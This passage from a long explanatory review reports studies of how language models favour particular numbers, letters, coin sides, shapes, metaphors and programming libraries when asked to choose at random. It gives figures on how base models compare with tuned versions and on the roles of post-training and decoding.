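|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

For ranges up to 10, the tuned models nearly all favour the same number. For larger ranges, no number is the favourite in even half of the conditions. From 1 to 100, 42 was the favourite in the most conditions, followed by 73 in six, 47 and 53 in two each, and 37 in one. All three of Coronado-Blázquez's favourites are on this list, but none comes first. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* also found that 42 was the most common pick, in 78% of calls to its main model, while five other model families favoured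 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

A few shared rules about which numbers look random would explain the sharp drop in agreement. In the range 1 to 5, excluding the endpoints and even numbers leaves only the number 3. In the range 1 to 100, excluding those and the multiples of 5 still leaves 39 numbers, so models following the same rules could easily pick different ones. But these rules can't fully explain the choices, because 14 and 42 are both even. Coronado-Blázquez attributes the popularity of 42 to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where it is the answer to the ultimate question of life.

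The favourite also varies as a fraction of the range. Ansari divided each leading favourite by the top of its range and got 0.60, 0.70, 0.70, 0.57 and 0.42.

### The same question in other languages

Coronado-Blázquez translated the prompt into Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. The usual favourites mostly stayed the same, with several exceptions. For the range 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 usually answered 3, but in Japanese it usually answered 1, an endpoint that models otherwise almost never gave. For 1 to 10, DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian.

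Language also changed how often a model picked its favourite number. At temperature 2.0, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in 100% of calls in English, 92% in Hindi and 80% in Russian, but 57% in French, 54% in Spanish and 34% in Japanese. With 100 calls per language, the standard errors are at most 5 percentage points, so the gap between English and Japanese is far too large to be sampling noise.

The amount and kind of training text in each language, or the wording of the translated prompt, could matter as much as local number customs in explaining these differences. The study cannot separate these causes because it used only one prompt per language. Number customs fit some of the results but not others. Gauvrit and Delahaye mention that lottery players in Taiwan prefer 8 to 7, which would fit Llama's 8 in Chinese but not its 8 in Russian. *Special Number or a Mere Numerical Array?* found that Japanese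 participants also favoured 7, which is considered lucky in Japan, yet Gemini 2.0 gave 7 least often in Japanese.

### Endpoints, round numbers and odd numbers

Ansari also compared whole groups of numbers, and the table gives the median result across conditions. In every row, 1 means no preference. The endpoint rows compare the probability of the first or last number with the average probability of the numbers in between. The round-number rows compare a group's total probability with what it would be if every number were equally likely, leaving out the endpoints. The last two rows compare the average probability of an odd number with that of an even number, after some exclusions explained below.

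| Comparison | Models | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest number (1) | Base | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| | Tuned | 0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Highest number | Base | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| | Tuned | 0.0007 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Multiples of 10 | Base | – | – | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
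| | Tuned | – | – | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Base | – | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| | Tuned | – | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Odd against even | Base | – | – | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| | Tuned | – | – | 1.64 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

The clearest result is that models pick the endpoints of a range less often than other numbers. Base models pick them about a third to three-fifths as often, and tuned models almost never pick them. Exceptions outside Ansari's sample include Gemini 2.0, which picked 1 in Japanese, and the model family that favoured 1 in the range 1 to 100.

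A low ratio for round numbers doesn't by itself show that models avoid them, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one number gives every other number less than an even share. Total variation distance offers a rough check, since it equals the total shortfall of the numbers below an even share. From 1 to 100, the median distance for tuned models was 0.842. In a model with that distance, the numbers below an even share get on average at most $1 - 0.842/0.99 \approx 0.15$ of an even share. The ratio of 0.16 for the other multiples of 5 is therefore about what concentration alone would produce. The ratio for multiples of 10 is well below that, so tuned models seem to avoid those in particular.

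The models' individual favourites show the same pattern. Of the 15 tuned models that Ansari compared with their base versions, four had 15 or 25 as their favourite from 1 to 30, and none had 10 or 20. The result for 1 to 100 deserves the most weight because that range has nine multiples of 10 below its upper limit, while 1 to 30 has only two.

### Why the odd-number effect needs controls

A simple count makes the preference for odd numbers look much stronger than it is. From 1 to 5, tuned models gave odd numbers other than the endpoints 4.40 times the probability they would have if all five numbers were equally likely. The only such number is 3, so the ratio just means that 3 had a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.20.

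The same thing can happen in longer ranges. Suppose a model picking from 1 to 20 gives 17 a probability of 0.62 and every other number 0.02. The odd numbers then total 0.80, which is 1.6 times the 0.50 expected from a uniform choice. Yet apart from 17, the model treats odd and even numbers alike. Every multiple of 10 is even, so a model that avoids round numbers will also give more odd answers without preferring odd numbers as such. Models almost never choose the endpoint 1, which lowers the odd total.

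Ansari therefore removed the endpoints, all multiples of 5 and each model's favourite before comparing the remaining odd and even numbers. In the ranges 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, 21 of the 33 tuned conditions preferred odd numbers, which could easily be chance. From 1 to 100, 27 of 33 did. All 16 base conditions also leaned towards odd numbers at that range, though only slightly. Some tuned models divide most of their probability among two or three numbers, so Ansari also tried removing the top three, which lowered the tuned median for 1 to 100 from 2.09 to 1.20. The preference for odd numbers is probably real, but it is modest and varies a lot between models.

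A preference for prime numbers is even harder to establish. Coronado-Blázquez says the most popular answers in that study were all prime, but the list includes 4. After Ansari's exclusions, the only odd numbers from 1 to 30 that are not prime are 9, 21 and 27, which are all multiples of 3. A model that favours primes would therefore look the same as one that avoids multiples of 3.

### Do models copy human choices?

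Tuned models avoid the endpoints, lean towards odd numbers in the longest range, and favour 7 from 1 to 10, all of which match Kubovy and Psotka's account. But they don't avoid midpoints. Their favourite from 1 to 5 is 3, the exact middle. For the longer ranges, Ansari ranked the middle number that is not a multiple of 5 against similar numbers. Its median percentile in tuned models was 67, 57, 55 and 41 as the range grew from 10 to 100. An avoided number would rank near the bottom, so tuned models avoid the middle number at most slightly, and only from 1 to 100.

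Ansari counts round-number avoidance as a second mismatch because it isn't part of Kubovy and Psotka's explanation. But the ranges Kubovy and Psotka used could hardly have revealed it. In each one (0 to 9, the twenties and the seventies), the only multiple of 10 is the first number, which people might avoid anyway because it is an endpoint. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal survey of 200,000 people by the YouTube channel Veritasium, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices from 1 to 100. The channel's viewers are not a random sample, but the survey suggests that people and tuned models may share this habit too.

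People's and models' favourite numbers match less well when the range extends above 10. Discover's *The Power of...7 ?* reports an informal poll in which 7 and 17 were equally popular choices from 1 to 20. In Ansari's data for that range, 14 was the favourite in 12 tuned conditions and 13 in eight, while 7 and 17 led in only two each. From 1 to 100, the Veritasium survey found that people liked 7, 37, 73 and 77, and Coronado-Blázquez found that 37 and 73 were also among models' favourites. Nelson's much smaller group had different favourites. Coronado-Blázquez also says that people and models both lean towards larger numbers, but Nelson's random answers averaged slightly below the middle of the range.

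(Coronado-Blázquez supports the claim that people pick 3 or 4 from 1 to 5 with Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*. The adults in that study produced long sequences of numbers from 1 to 10 and used 1, 2 and 3 most, and sequences are a poor comparison for single picks.)

Models and people differ most in how often they choose the favourite number. About 28% of people choose 7 from ten digits, while several models choose it in at least 80% of calls. A model that reproduced the distribution of human answers would choose 7 only about 28% of the time. Human text may explain why 7 is the most common answer, but the higher rate in models must have another cause.

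A more direct test would be to give a model Kubovy and Psotka's variations of the question. If the model had a fixed tendency to output 7, it should still do so when asked for a number from 6 to 15 or given the hint "Like 7". If it had learned the human habit of trying to look spontaneous, it should choose 7 less often in both cases. No published study seems to have measured either.

### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

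The best evidence on number picks from newer commercial models comes from *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and two Qwen3 models to sample evenly from the digits 0 to 9, with 1,024 independent calls to each. All four failed the chi-square test by a very wide margin. The team reports that models typically favoured particular numbers, such as 7 and 42, or the middle of the range, but it charts the distributions without listing exact shares.

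All four are reasoning models. When Gu and colleagues turned reasoning off in Qwen3-8B and asked for a number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 every time. Reasoning may also change which number a model picks most often. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B favoured 7 and 5 among the digits 0 to 9. With it off, the open models Gu and colleagues examined favoured digits such as 3, 4 and 5. OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 2025 model, gave 3 a probability of 69% and 7 only 15%. People favour 7 in this range, so even the match between models and people on 7 does not hold for every model and prompt. The same comparison is impossible for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro because Google does not allow users to turn their reasoning off.

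The reasoning text shows that thinking longer doesn't produce an even choice because the models describe random procedures without carrying them out. In more than 60% of calls, DeepSeek-R1 proposed using a Python function it couldn't run. It often chose on "instinct" in the end, frequently naming 42 or 73. Gu and colleagues reproduce a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in which the model imagines a random number generator producing a 3, then answers 8.

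Other 2026 studies, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, include newer models but don't report which numbers those models favour. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could imitate 448 random processes, such as drawing from a bell curve or predicting the output of a program that uses random numbers. They called each model 100 times independently for each process and counted a success if a statistical test did not detect a difference between the model's answers and the process. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 15.18% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 4.7%. Reasoning improved scores somewhat, but no model scored above 40%.

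Informal tests suggest that the old favourites persist in commercial chatbots. Leslie reports that Springboards, an advertising consultancy, asked three chatbots for a random number from 1 to 10, 100 times each. GPT answered 7 in 92 calls, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100, but Leslie does not give the model versions or settings. An unreviewed preprint, *Emergent Numeric Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 and two Gemini models answered 27 in more than 92% of over 800 new sessions when told to "Pick a number between 1 and 50". The prompt did not ask for a random number, and no other study here used that range, so the result is hard to check against the others. There appears to be no systematic count of how often the leading commercial models of late 2026 pick each number, with or without reasoning.

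## What do models pick among letters, colours, words, names and shapes?

Models choose unevenly among letters, coin sides, shapes and metaphors as well as numbers, although how unevenly depends a lot on the model and on what it is choosing. Their favourite numbers might be explained by how random those numbers look, since some seem more random than others because they are odd or lie away from the ends of the range. That explanation is harder to apply to coin sides, which don't differ in that way, or to letters, which hardly do.

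### Letters, coin flips and second choices

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to pick uniformly at random in five formats. They made 200 independent calls for each format at temperature 1.0.

| Request | Favourite | Its share | Even share | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% | 15 of 100 |
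| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% | 4 of 10 |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 3.8% | 16 of 26 |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% | 2 of 2 |
| Decimal from 0 to 1 | none reported | – | – | all between 0.27 and 0.76 |

GPT-4o's decimals averaged 0.55, close to the expected 0.50, but they clustered in the middle. All 200 fell between 0.27 and 0.76, whereas about half of uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 would fall outside that range.

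The letters were less concentrated than the integers. G came up 12 times as often as it should have, but more than half of the answers were other letters. (G is the seventh letter, which may be a coincidence.)

Jang and colleagues then banned each favourite by name and made another 200 calls. GPT-4o never gave a banned answer. When told "Do not pick 42", it answered 37 in 52% of calls. With 7 banned, it answered 3 in 71% of calls. With G banned, it picked K most often, but only 16% of the time, and 22 of the 25 remaining letters appeared at least once.

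GPT-4o therefore seems to have a ranked set of defaults, so that banning the top one brings up the next. The ranking is steep for numbers and shallow for letters. The simplest version of this idea makes a testable prediction. If a ban removes one option and leaves the others in proportion, an option with probability $p_i$ before the ban has a probability after it of

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{1 - p_{\text{fav}}}$$

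where $p_{\text{fav}}$ is the favourite's original probability. For 37 to reach 0.52 in this way, it must have started at about 0.12, or roughly 23 of the original 200 picks. K must have started at about 0.08, or 17 picks. If the original counts were very different, the new wording must have changed the probabilities as well as removing an option.

The test shows that GPT-4o isn't limited to one string of characters. It can't show whether the model prefers 42, because a ranked set of defaults and a ranked set of preferences would produce the same result. Someone who likes chocolate ice cream best and vanilla second will also order vanilla when the chocolate runs out.

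Strong favourites are common in other models but not universal. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in every call, Gemini 3 Flash gave 42 in 91% and Llama 3.3 70B gave 53 in 89%. GPT-5.4 gave its favourite, 73, in only 11% of calls. It used 59 different numbers in 200 calls, compared with the roughly 87 expected if every number were equally likely.

### Coin flips in four languages

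*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduces RandomBench, a set of 200 tasks intended to have no best answer, half of them with an image. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues gave each task 50 times to seven models from 2025 and 2026, at temperature 1.0 and with reasoning suppressed. Their main measure, the randomness index (RI), is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum, which is $\ln K$ for $K$ options. RI is 1 when a model picks every option equally often and 0 when it always gives the same answer. $K^{RI}$ is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy.

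The average index for English text tasks ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 Fast. For image tasks, it ranged from 0.07 for Claude to 0.68 for Grok. These averages are hard to interpret because some tasks are not neutral. In one, an option is labelled "Recommended", and in another, the model chooses between a 90% success rate and a 10% failure rate. A third does not call for a random pick, because the model has to name the animal in a drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it.

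The individual tasks are more useful, and the coin flip is the simplest of them. The table gives the percentage of calls that returned the more common side.

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84 | 54 | 96 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 96 | 90 | 98 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94 | 96 | 70 | 78 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66 | 52 | 64 | 72 |
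| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 98 | 66 | 78 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68 | 74 | 54 | 72 |

If a fair coin is flipped 50 times, there is about a 97% chance that neither side comes up more than 64% of the time. Only seven of the 28 results in the table are within that limit. Five of the seven models stay within the limit in at least one language, but none does so in more than two.

The favoured side can also change with the language. Claude nearly always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but usually heads in French. Qwen leaned towards tails in English and heads in Chinese. The language itself may not be the cause, because translation also changes the wording. Within English, GPT-5.1 and Gemini leaned towards heads, while Claude, Grok, Kimi and Qwen leaned towards tails. These results fit a default that depends on the prompt much better than a liking for heads or tails.

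Kimi K2.5's answers differed even more between Chinese and English when the task was to pick an integer from −10 to 10. In Chinese it gave the same integer in all 50 calls, for an index of 0. In English its index was 0.73, which is equivalent to using about nine of the 21 integers equally often. Uniform random choice would average about 0.93 over 50 draws, so Zheng and colleagues overstate the evenness of the English answers when they call them nearly uniform. The difference between the languages is still very large. Claude gave a single integer in both languages, and most of the other models favoured 3, 7 and their negatives.

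The results for four-digit PINs are less clear. Zheng and colleagues report indices above 0.87 for most models, the exception being Claude, which kept returning the same PIN. But 50 calls can return at most 50 different PINs, so the formula cannot give more than $\ln 50 / \ln 10{,}000 \approx 0.42$. The researchers may have scored each digit separately, or divided by $\ln 50$. Even 50 different PINs would be weak evidence that a model chooses evenly, because a model that used only 2,000 of the 10,000 possible PINs would return no repeats in 50 calls about half the time.

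### Shapes and pictures

When RandomBench showed models a picture of several shapes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the triangle in every English call. It never chose the triangle in French, and in Chinese it chose either a star or the triangle. Kimi chose a green star in all 50 Chinese calls and 38 of 50 English ones, while Qwen chose it about 40 times in each language. The pictures were the same in every language. A green star has a colour, a shape and a place in the picture, and these results do not show which of these led the models to choose it.

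Position may affect models' choices more than Zheng and colleagues allow. One task shows a row of four roses, identical except that one is blurred too slightly for people to notice without careful comparison. Claude picked the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English calls and all 50 Chinese calls, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that it did so because of the blur. But the blurred rose was third in the row, and models also favoured the third position in tasks without a blur. When a task offered four empty options, most models preferred C. When α, β, γ and δ replaced A to D as labels, Claude chose γ in 86% of calls and Grok chose it in 72%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the frequency of γ in scientific writing, but γ is also the third label. Moving the blur to each of the other roses in turn would show whether the blur itself affects the choice.

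In the most extreme version of the label test, the options were random strings of characters. Claude picked one of them, "tag_9lifub", 84% of the time. Nobody had used that string before, so Claude could not have learned to favour it from human writing. The string's place in the list or the tokens that make it up are more likely causes.

The arrow tasks give better evidence of a favourite that does not depend on position. Models had to choose a direction at random from four arrows, which appeared in a cross, in the four quadrants of a picture or in a single row. Overall, right and up were the most popular directions in all three layouts, though some models sometimes preferred left.

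### Words and colours

The fullest figures for single words come from Parikh's census, in which the favourite averaged 63% of the pooled answers. So in a typical category, the favourite word took a larger share of the answers from a hundred different models than GPT-4o's favourite letter took of its own repeated answers. Letters may produce weaker favourites because no letter is especially typical, while categories such as trees and painters have members that come to mind first.

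*Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) compared models with people on 17 colours. Participants saw a colour and chose the word that went best with it, in categories such as taste, emotion and landscape. Models' answers generally had lower entropy than people's, which means that models had narrower associations with a given colour. The test did not measure which colour a model would name if asked for one.

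### Details that a request leaves open

Most users never ask for a random letter, but they often make requests that require a model to make up a detail. Jang and colleagues asked four small open models five open-ended survey questions, 200 times each. One question asked which US city the respondent lived in, which a language model has to make up because it doesn't live anywhere. Qwen3-8B's answers had an entropy of 0.38 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms), equivalent to about 1.5 equally common cities. Llama-3.1-8B's answers had an entropy of 3.35 nats, equivalent to about 28 cities. For the question about occupation, the equivalents were about two jobs for Qwen2.5-7B and 46 for Llama. The measure counts different phrasings of the same answer as different answers, so it may overstate the variety.

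Models can be just as repetitive when they invent people. Zhao and colleagues asked five models to describe a person for an image generator and to sample the person's sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour from stated distributions. They made 1,000 independent calls to each model. The target was 50.5% women, but four of the models produced women in 97% to 100% of calls. The fifth, DeepSeek, came close to the target with 48%.

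The prompt may partly explain these results, because its one example was a Hispanic woman in a blue coat. But the models did not simply copy the example. Llama 3.3 described 95.5% of its people as white, against a target of 57.5%, and never described anyone as Hispanic.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. They selected 100 requests based on real chatbot conversations, collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, and analysed 25 of the models in detail. These were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025.

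Long answers rarely match word for word, so Jiang and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared two embeddings $a$ and $b$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair.

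Some answers matched exactly. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." These models come from the same developer, so they may share much of their training. More surprisingly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases.

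### How much do different models agree?

Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format whatever they say, which may account for part of a similarity of 0.8. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that this only gives a sense of the scale. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

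Pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues decided which ideas were different. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but scores above 0.8 were still two to three times as common in Jiang and colleagues' data as among answers with different ideas.

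Direct counts of the ideas are easier to interpret. In its best-known example, *Artificial Hivemind* describes two main groups of responses to the request "Write a metaphor about time", a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. These figures total more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. Of the 617 responses that gave only one, 85% compared time to a river.

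Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled responses from 43 of the models in the original study. The river appeared in 90% of these responses and weaving in only 3%. They therefore reject the description of two groups, since there is one dominant idea and many rare ones. But this strengthens the case that models share a favourite. Two of the 750 newer responses drawn at random will both mention a river about 65% of the time.

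Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 11 other topics, including love, silence and food, and responses about time were among the least varied. On average across all 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that Claude could classify, or 39% of all responses.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 responses that 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight different models on average. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own way of answering, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Models therefore overlap a good deal on open-ended requests but remain partly distinguishable.

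Neither study compares the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus, so people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the responses, so they did not use them as a baseline.

### Programming languages and libraries

A request for a program usually leaves many technical choices open. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) examined these choices in eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one experiment, each model gave 100 responses to each of five requests for a Python project's initial code. The requests didn't name any libraries (packages of ready-made code).

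For the database project, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its responses. For the deep learning project, the models were about as consistent but used different libraries. GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow in 97% of its responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, and Mistral-7B always used Keras. Similarly, when picking a number from 1 to 100, several models each return one number almost every time, but the number differs between models.

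There can be good reasons for a default library or language. Someone who asks for a script without naming a language can probably run Python and easily find help with it. Python's popularity is itself a reason to choose it, because popular tools tend to have better documentation and work with more of what the user already has. No comparable reason supports choosing G as a random letter, and it would be no better a choice even if every model and every person picked it.

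Models may not choose Python for these reasons. Twist and colleagues suggest that Python's frequency in the training data or post-training may be responsible. A default with such a cause can still be sensible. One way to test whether the default responds to reasons is to change the reasons and see whether the choice changes.

Twist and colleagues did this with five projects for which Python is usually a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform and a system-level application, again leaving the language open. Eight models and five projects gave 40 combinations, and Python was still the most common language in 23. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. Python lost its lead in the other 17 combinations, so the default was not completely fixed. A first draft in Python can also be reasonable for trying out a design quickly.

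They also asked the models to rank the best languages and libraries for each project. These rankings were only weakly related to what the same models used when they wrote the code. Programmers who choose tools for stated reasons normally use the ones they recommend, so the mismatch suggests that much of the models' default choice is habit.

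## Why do models have favourites?

A model's favourites could come from the human writing in its training data, from post-training, or from the decoding software that picks the tokens. Human text seems to give the model a mild bias towards certain answers. Post-training makes the bias much stronger and often changes which answers the model favours, while decoding adds little at ordinary settings.

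### The tilt in base models

A base model's favourites must come from its prompt or from its training text, most of which people wrote. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Meta's open Llama 3.1 models for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base versions already gave 7 more often than any other number, by a small margin. Among the base models Ansari tested, 7 was also the most common favourite for 1 to 10.

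The base models' tilt is about as large as human habits would predict. In Kubovy and Psotka's pooled data, 28.4% of people chose 7, so human answers were at a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.184 from an even choice. When Ansari's models chose from 1 to 10, the median distance was 0.190 for the base models and 0.736 for the tuned ones. The comparison is rough because the human and model ranges differ slightly and two distributions can be equally uneven without favouring the same numbers. Still, human text could plausibly account for the base models' tilt.

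### Base models and their tuned versions

West and Potts compared the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. One version was Meta's assistant. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. The first of these was trained on example answers, the second on preference data as well, and the third with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. West and Potts collected 1,500 valid answers from each model.

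The base models' answers were less evenly spread than a true random source's, and the tuned models' chi-square values were roughly ten or more times higher than the base models'. Meta's assistant answered 7 most of the time. The version trained on example answers was the most even of the tuned models. The 70-billion-parameter models were less even than the smaller ones, in both base and tuned versions, so favourites are not limited to small models.

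Post-training also reduced repeats in the models' lists. A random list of ten integers from 0 to 10 usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, while every tuned model's lists most often had none. People also avoid repeats when they try to look random.

The difference also appears in choices that don't involve numbers. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that used their probabilities to counter their most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's assistant of the same size won 17% and lost 67%.

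These models all descend from one family, while Ansari's 15 pairs of small models cover several. The table shows each pair's distance from an even choice among the numbers 1 to 30, its favourites, and the probability of 17. The largest possible distance is 0.967, and an even choice would give each number a probability of 0.033.

| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned | P(17), base | P(17), tuned |
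|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 | 0.031 | 1.000 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 | 0.069 | 0.980 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 | 0.093 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 | 0.043 | 0.407 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 | 0.041 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 | 0.178 | 0.000 |
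| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 12 | 14 | 0.035 | 0.195 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 | 0.038 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 | 0.199 | 0.957 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 15 | 17 | 0.076 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 | 25 | 0.084 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 15 | 15 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
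| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 | 0.057 | 0.070 |

The increases in distance ranged from 0.115, for SmolLM2-1.7B, to 0.831, for gemma-3-4b, with a median of 0.482.

The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five, sometimes to almost zero. Ansari concludes that post-training concentrates a model's choices on a favourite number, but that the number differs between models.

### How much decoding adds

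Top-p sampling adds little to the unevenness. In Ansari's data for 1 to 30 at temperature 1.0, a top-p cutoff of 0.95 changed the distribution by a median total variation distance of 0.035 and a maximum of 0.082. The typical change from post-training was 0.482.

The effect can be larger at lower temperatures. At temperature 0.7, the cutoff raised the probability of Qwen3-0.6B's top answer from 0.58 to 0.80 on one machine and to 0.68 on another. Tiny rounding differences changed which numbers fell just inside the cutoff, so the first machine kept five possible answers and the second kept 11.

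If decoding caused the favourites, a higher temperature should remove them. West and Potts tested this on the 8-billion-parameter models by raising each tuned model's temperature until its next-token entropy at least matched the base model's. The tuned models' answers were still less evenly spread than the base model's. Much of the added randomness went to text that was not a valid answer.

The highest available temperature is too low to offset a strong favourite. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The scores of the two answers differed by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B at temperature 1. Bringing the odds down to 7 to 3 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

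### Which part of post-training matters?

Jang and colleagues ran several experiments on small open models to narrow down the cause. They used five tasks, each with a stated target distribution: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a coin weighted 70 to 30, and two uneven choices among five options. They made 200 calls for each task and measured the TV distance between the answers and the target. This test is broader than Ansari's because three of its five targets are uneven.

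Tuning increased the average distance from the target in all three model families, from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The weighted coin task was an exception for Llama, whose tuned version was closer to the target than its base version.

The Mistral result shows that training on human ratings cannot be the only cause of favourites. The model's developer describes its post-training as supervised fine-tuning alone, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers and no raters or programs score its own answers.

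The Allen Institute for AI released a version of OLMo-2-7B after each training stage, so the stages can be compared. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model and 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.411 after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. It reached 0.442 after the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

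Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 41% of the total increase, DPO for 44% and reinforcement learning for 15%. However, each stage started from the model the previous stage produced, so these shares do not measure what any stage would do alone. For example, DPO might have a larger or smaller effect if applied directly to the base model.

Jang and colleagues tested whether more training of any kind makes a model's answers more concentrated. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained further on trillions of tokens of text not aimed at following instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version of the same base model reached 0.540.

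A remaining weakness is that the base models saw three worked examples before each question, while the tuned models got an ordinary chat prompt. Jang and colleagues addressed this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to get the update $\tau$, then tested models with the weights

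$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\tau$$

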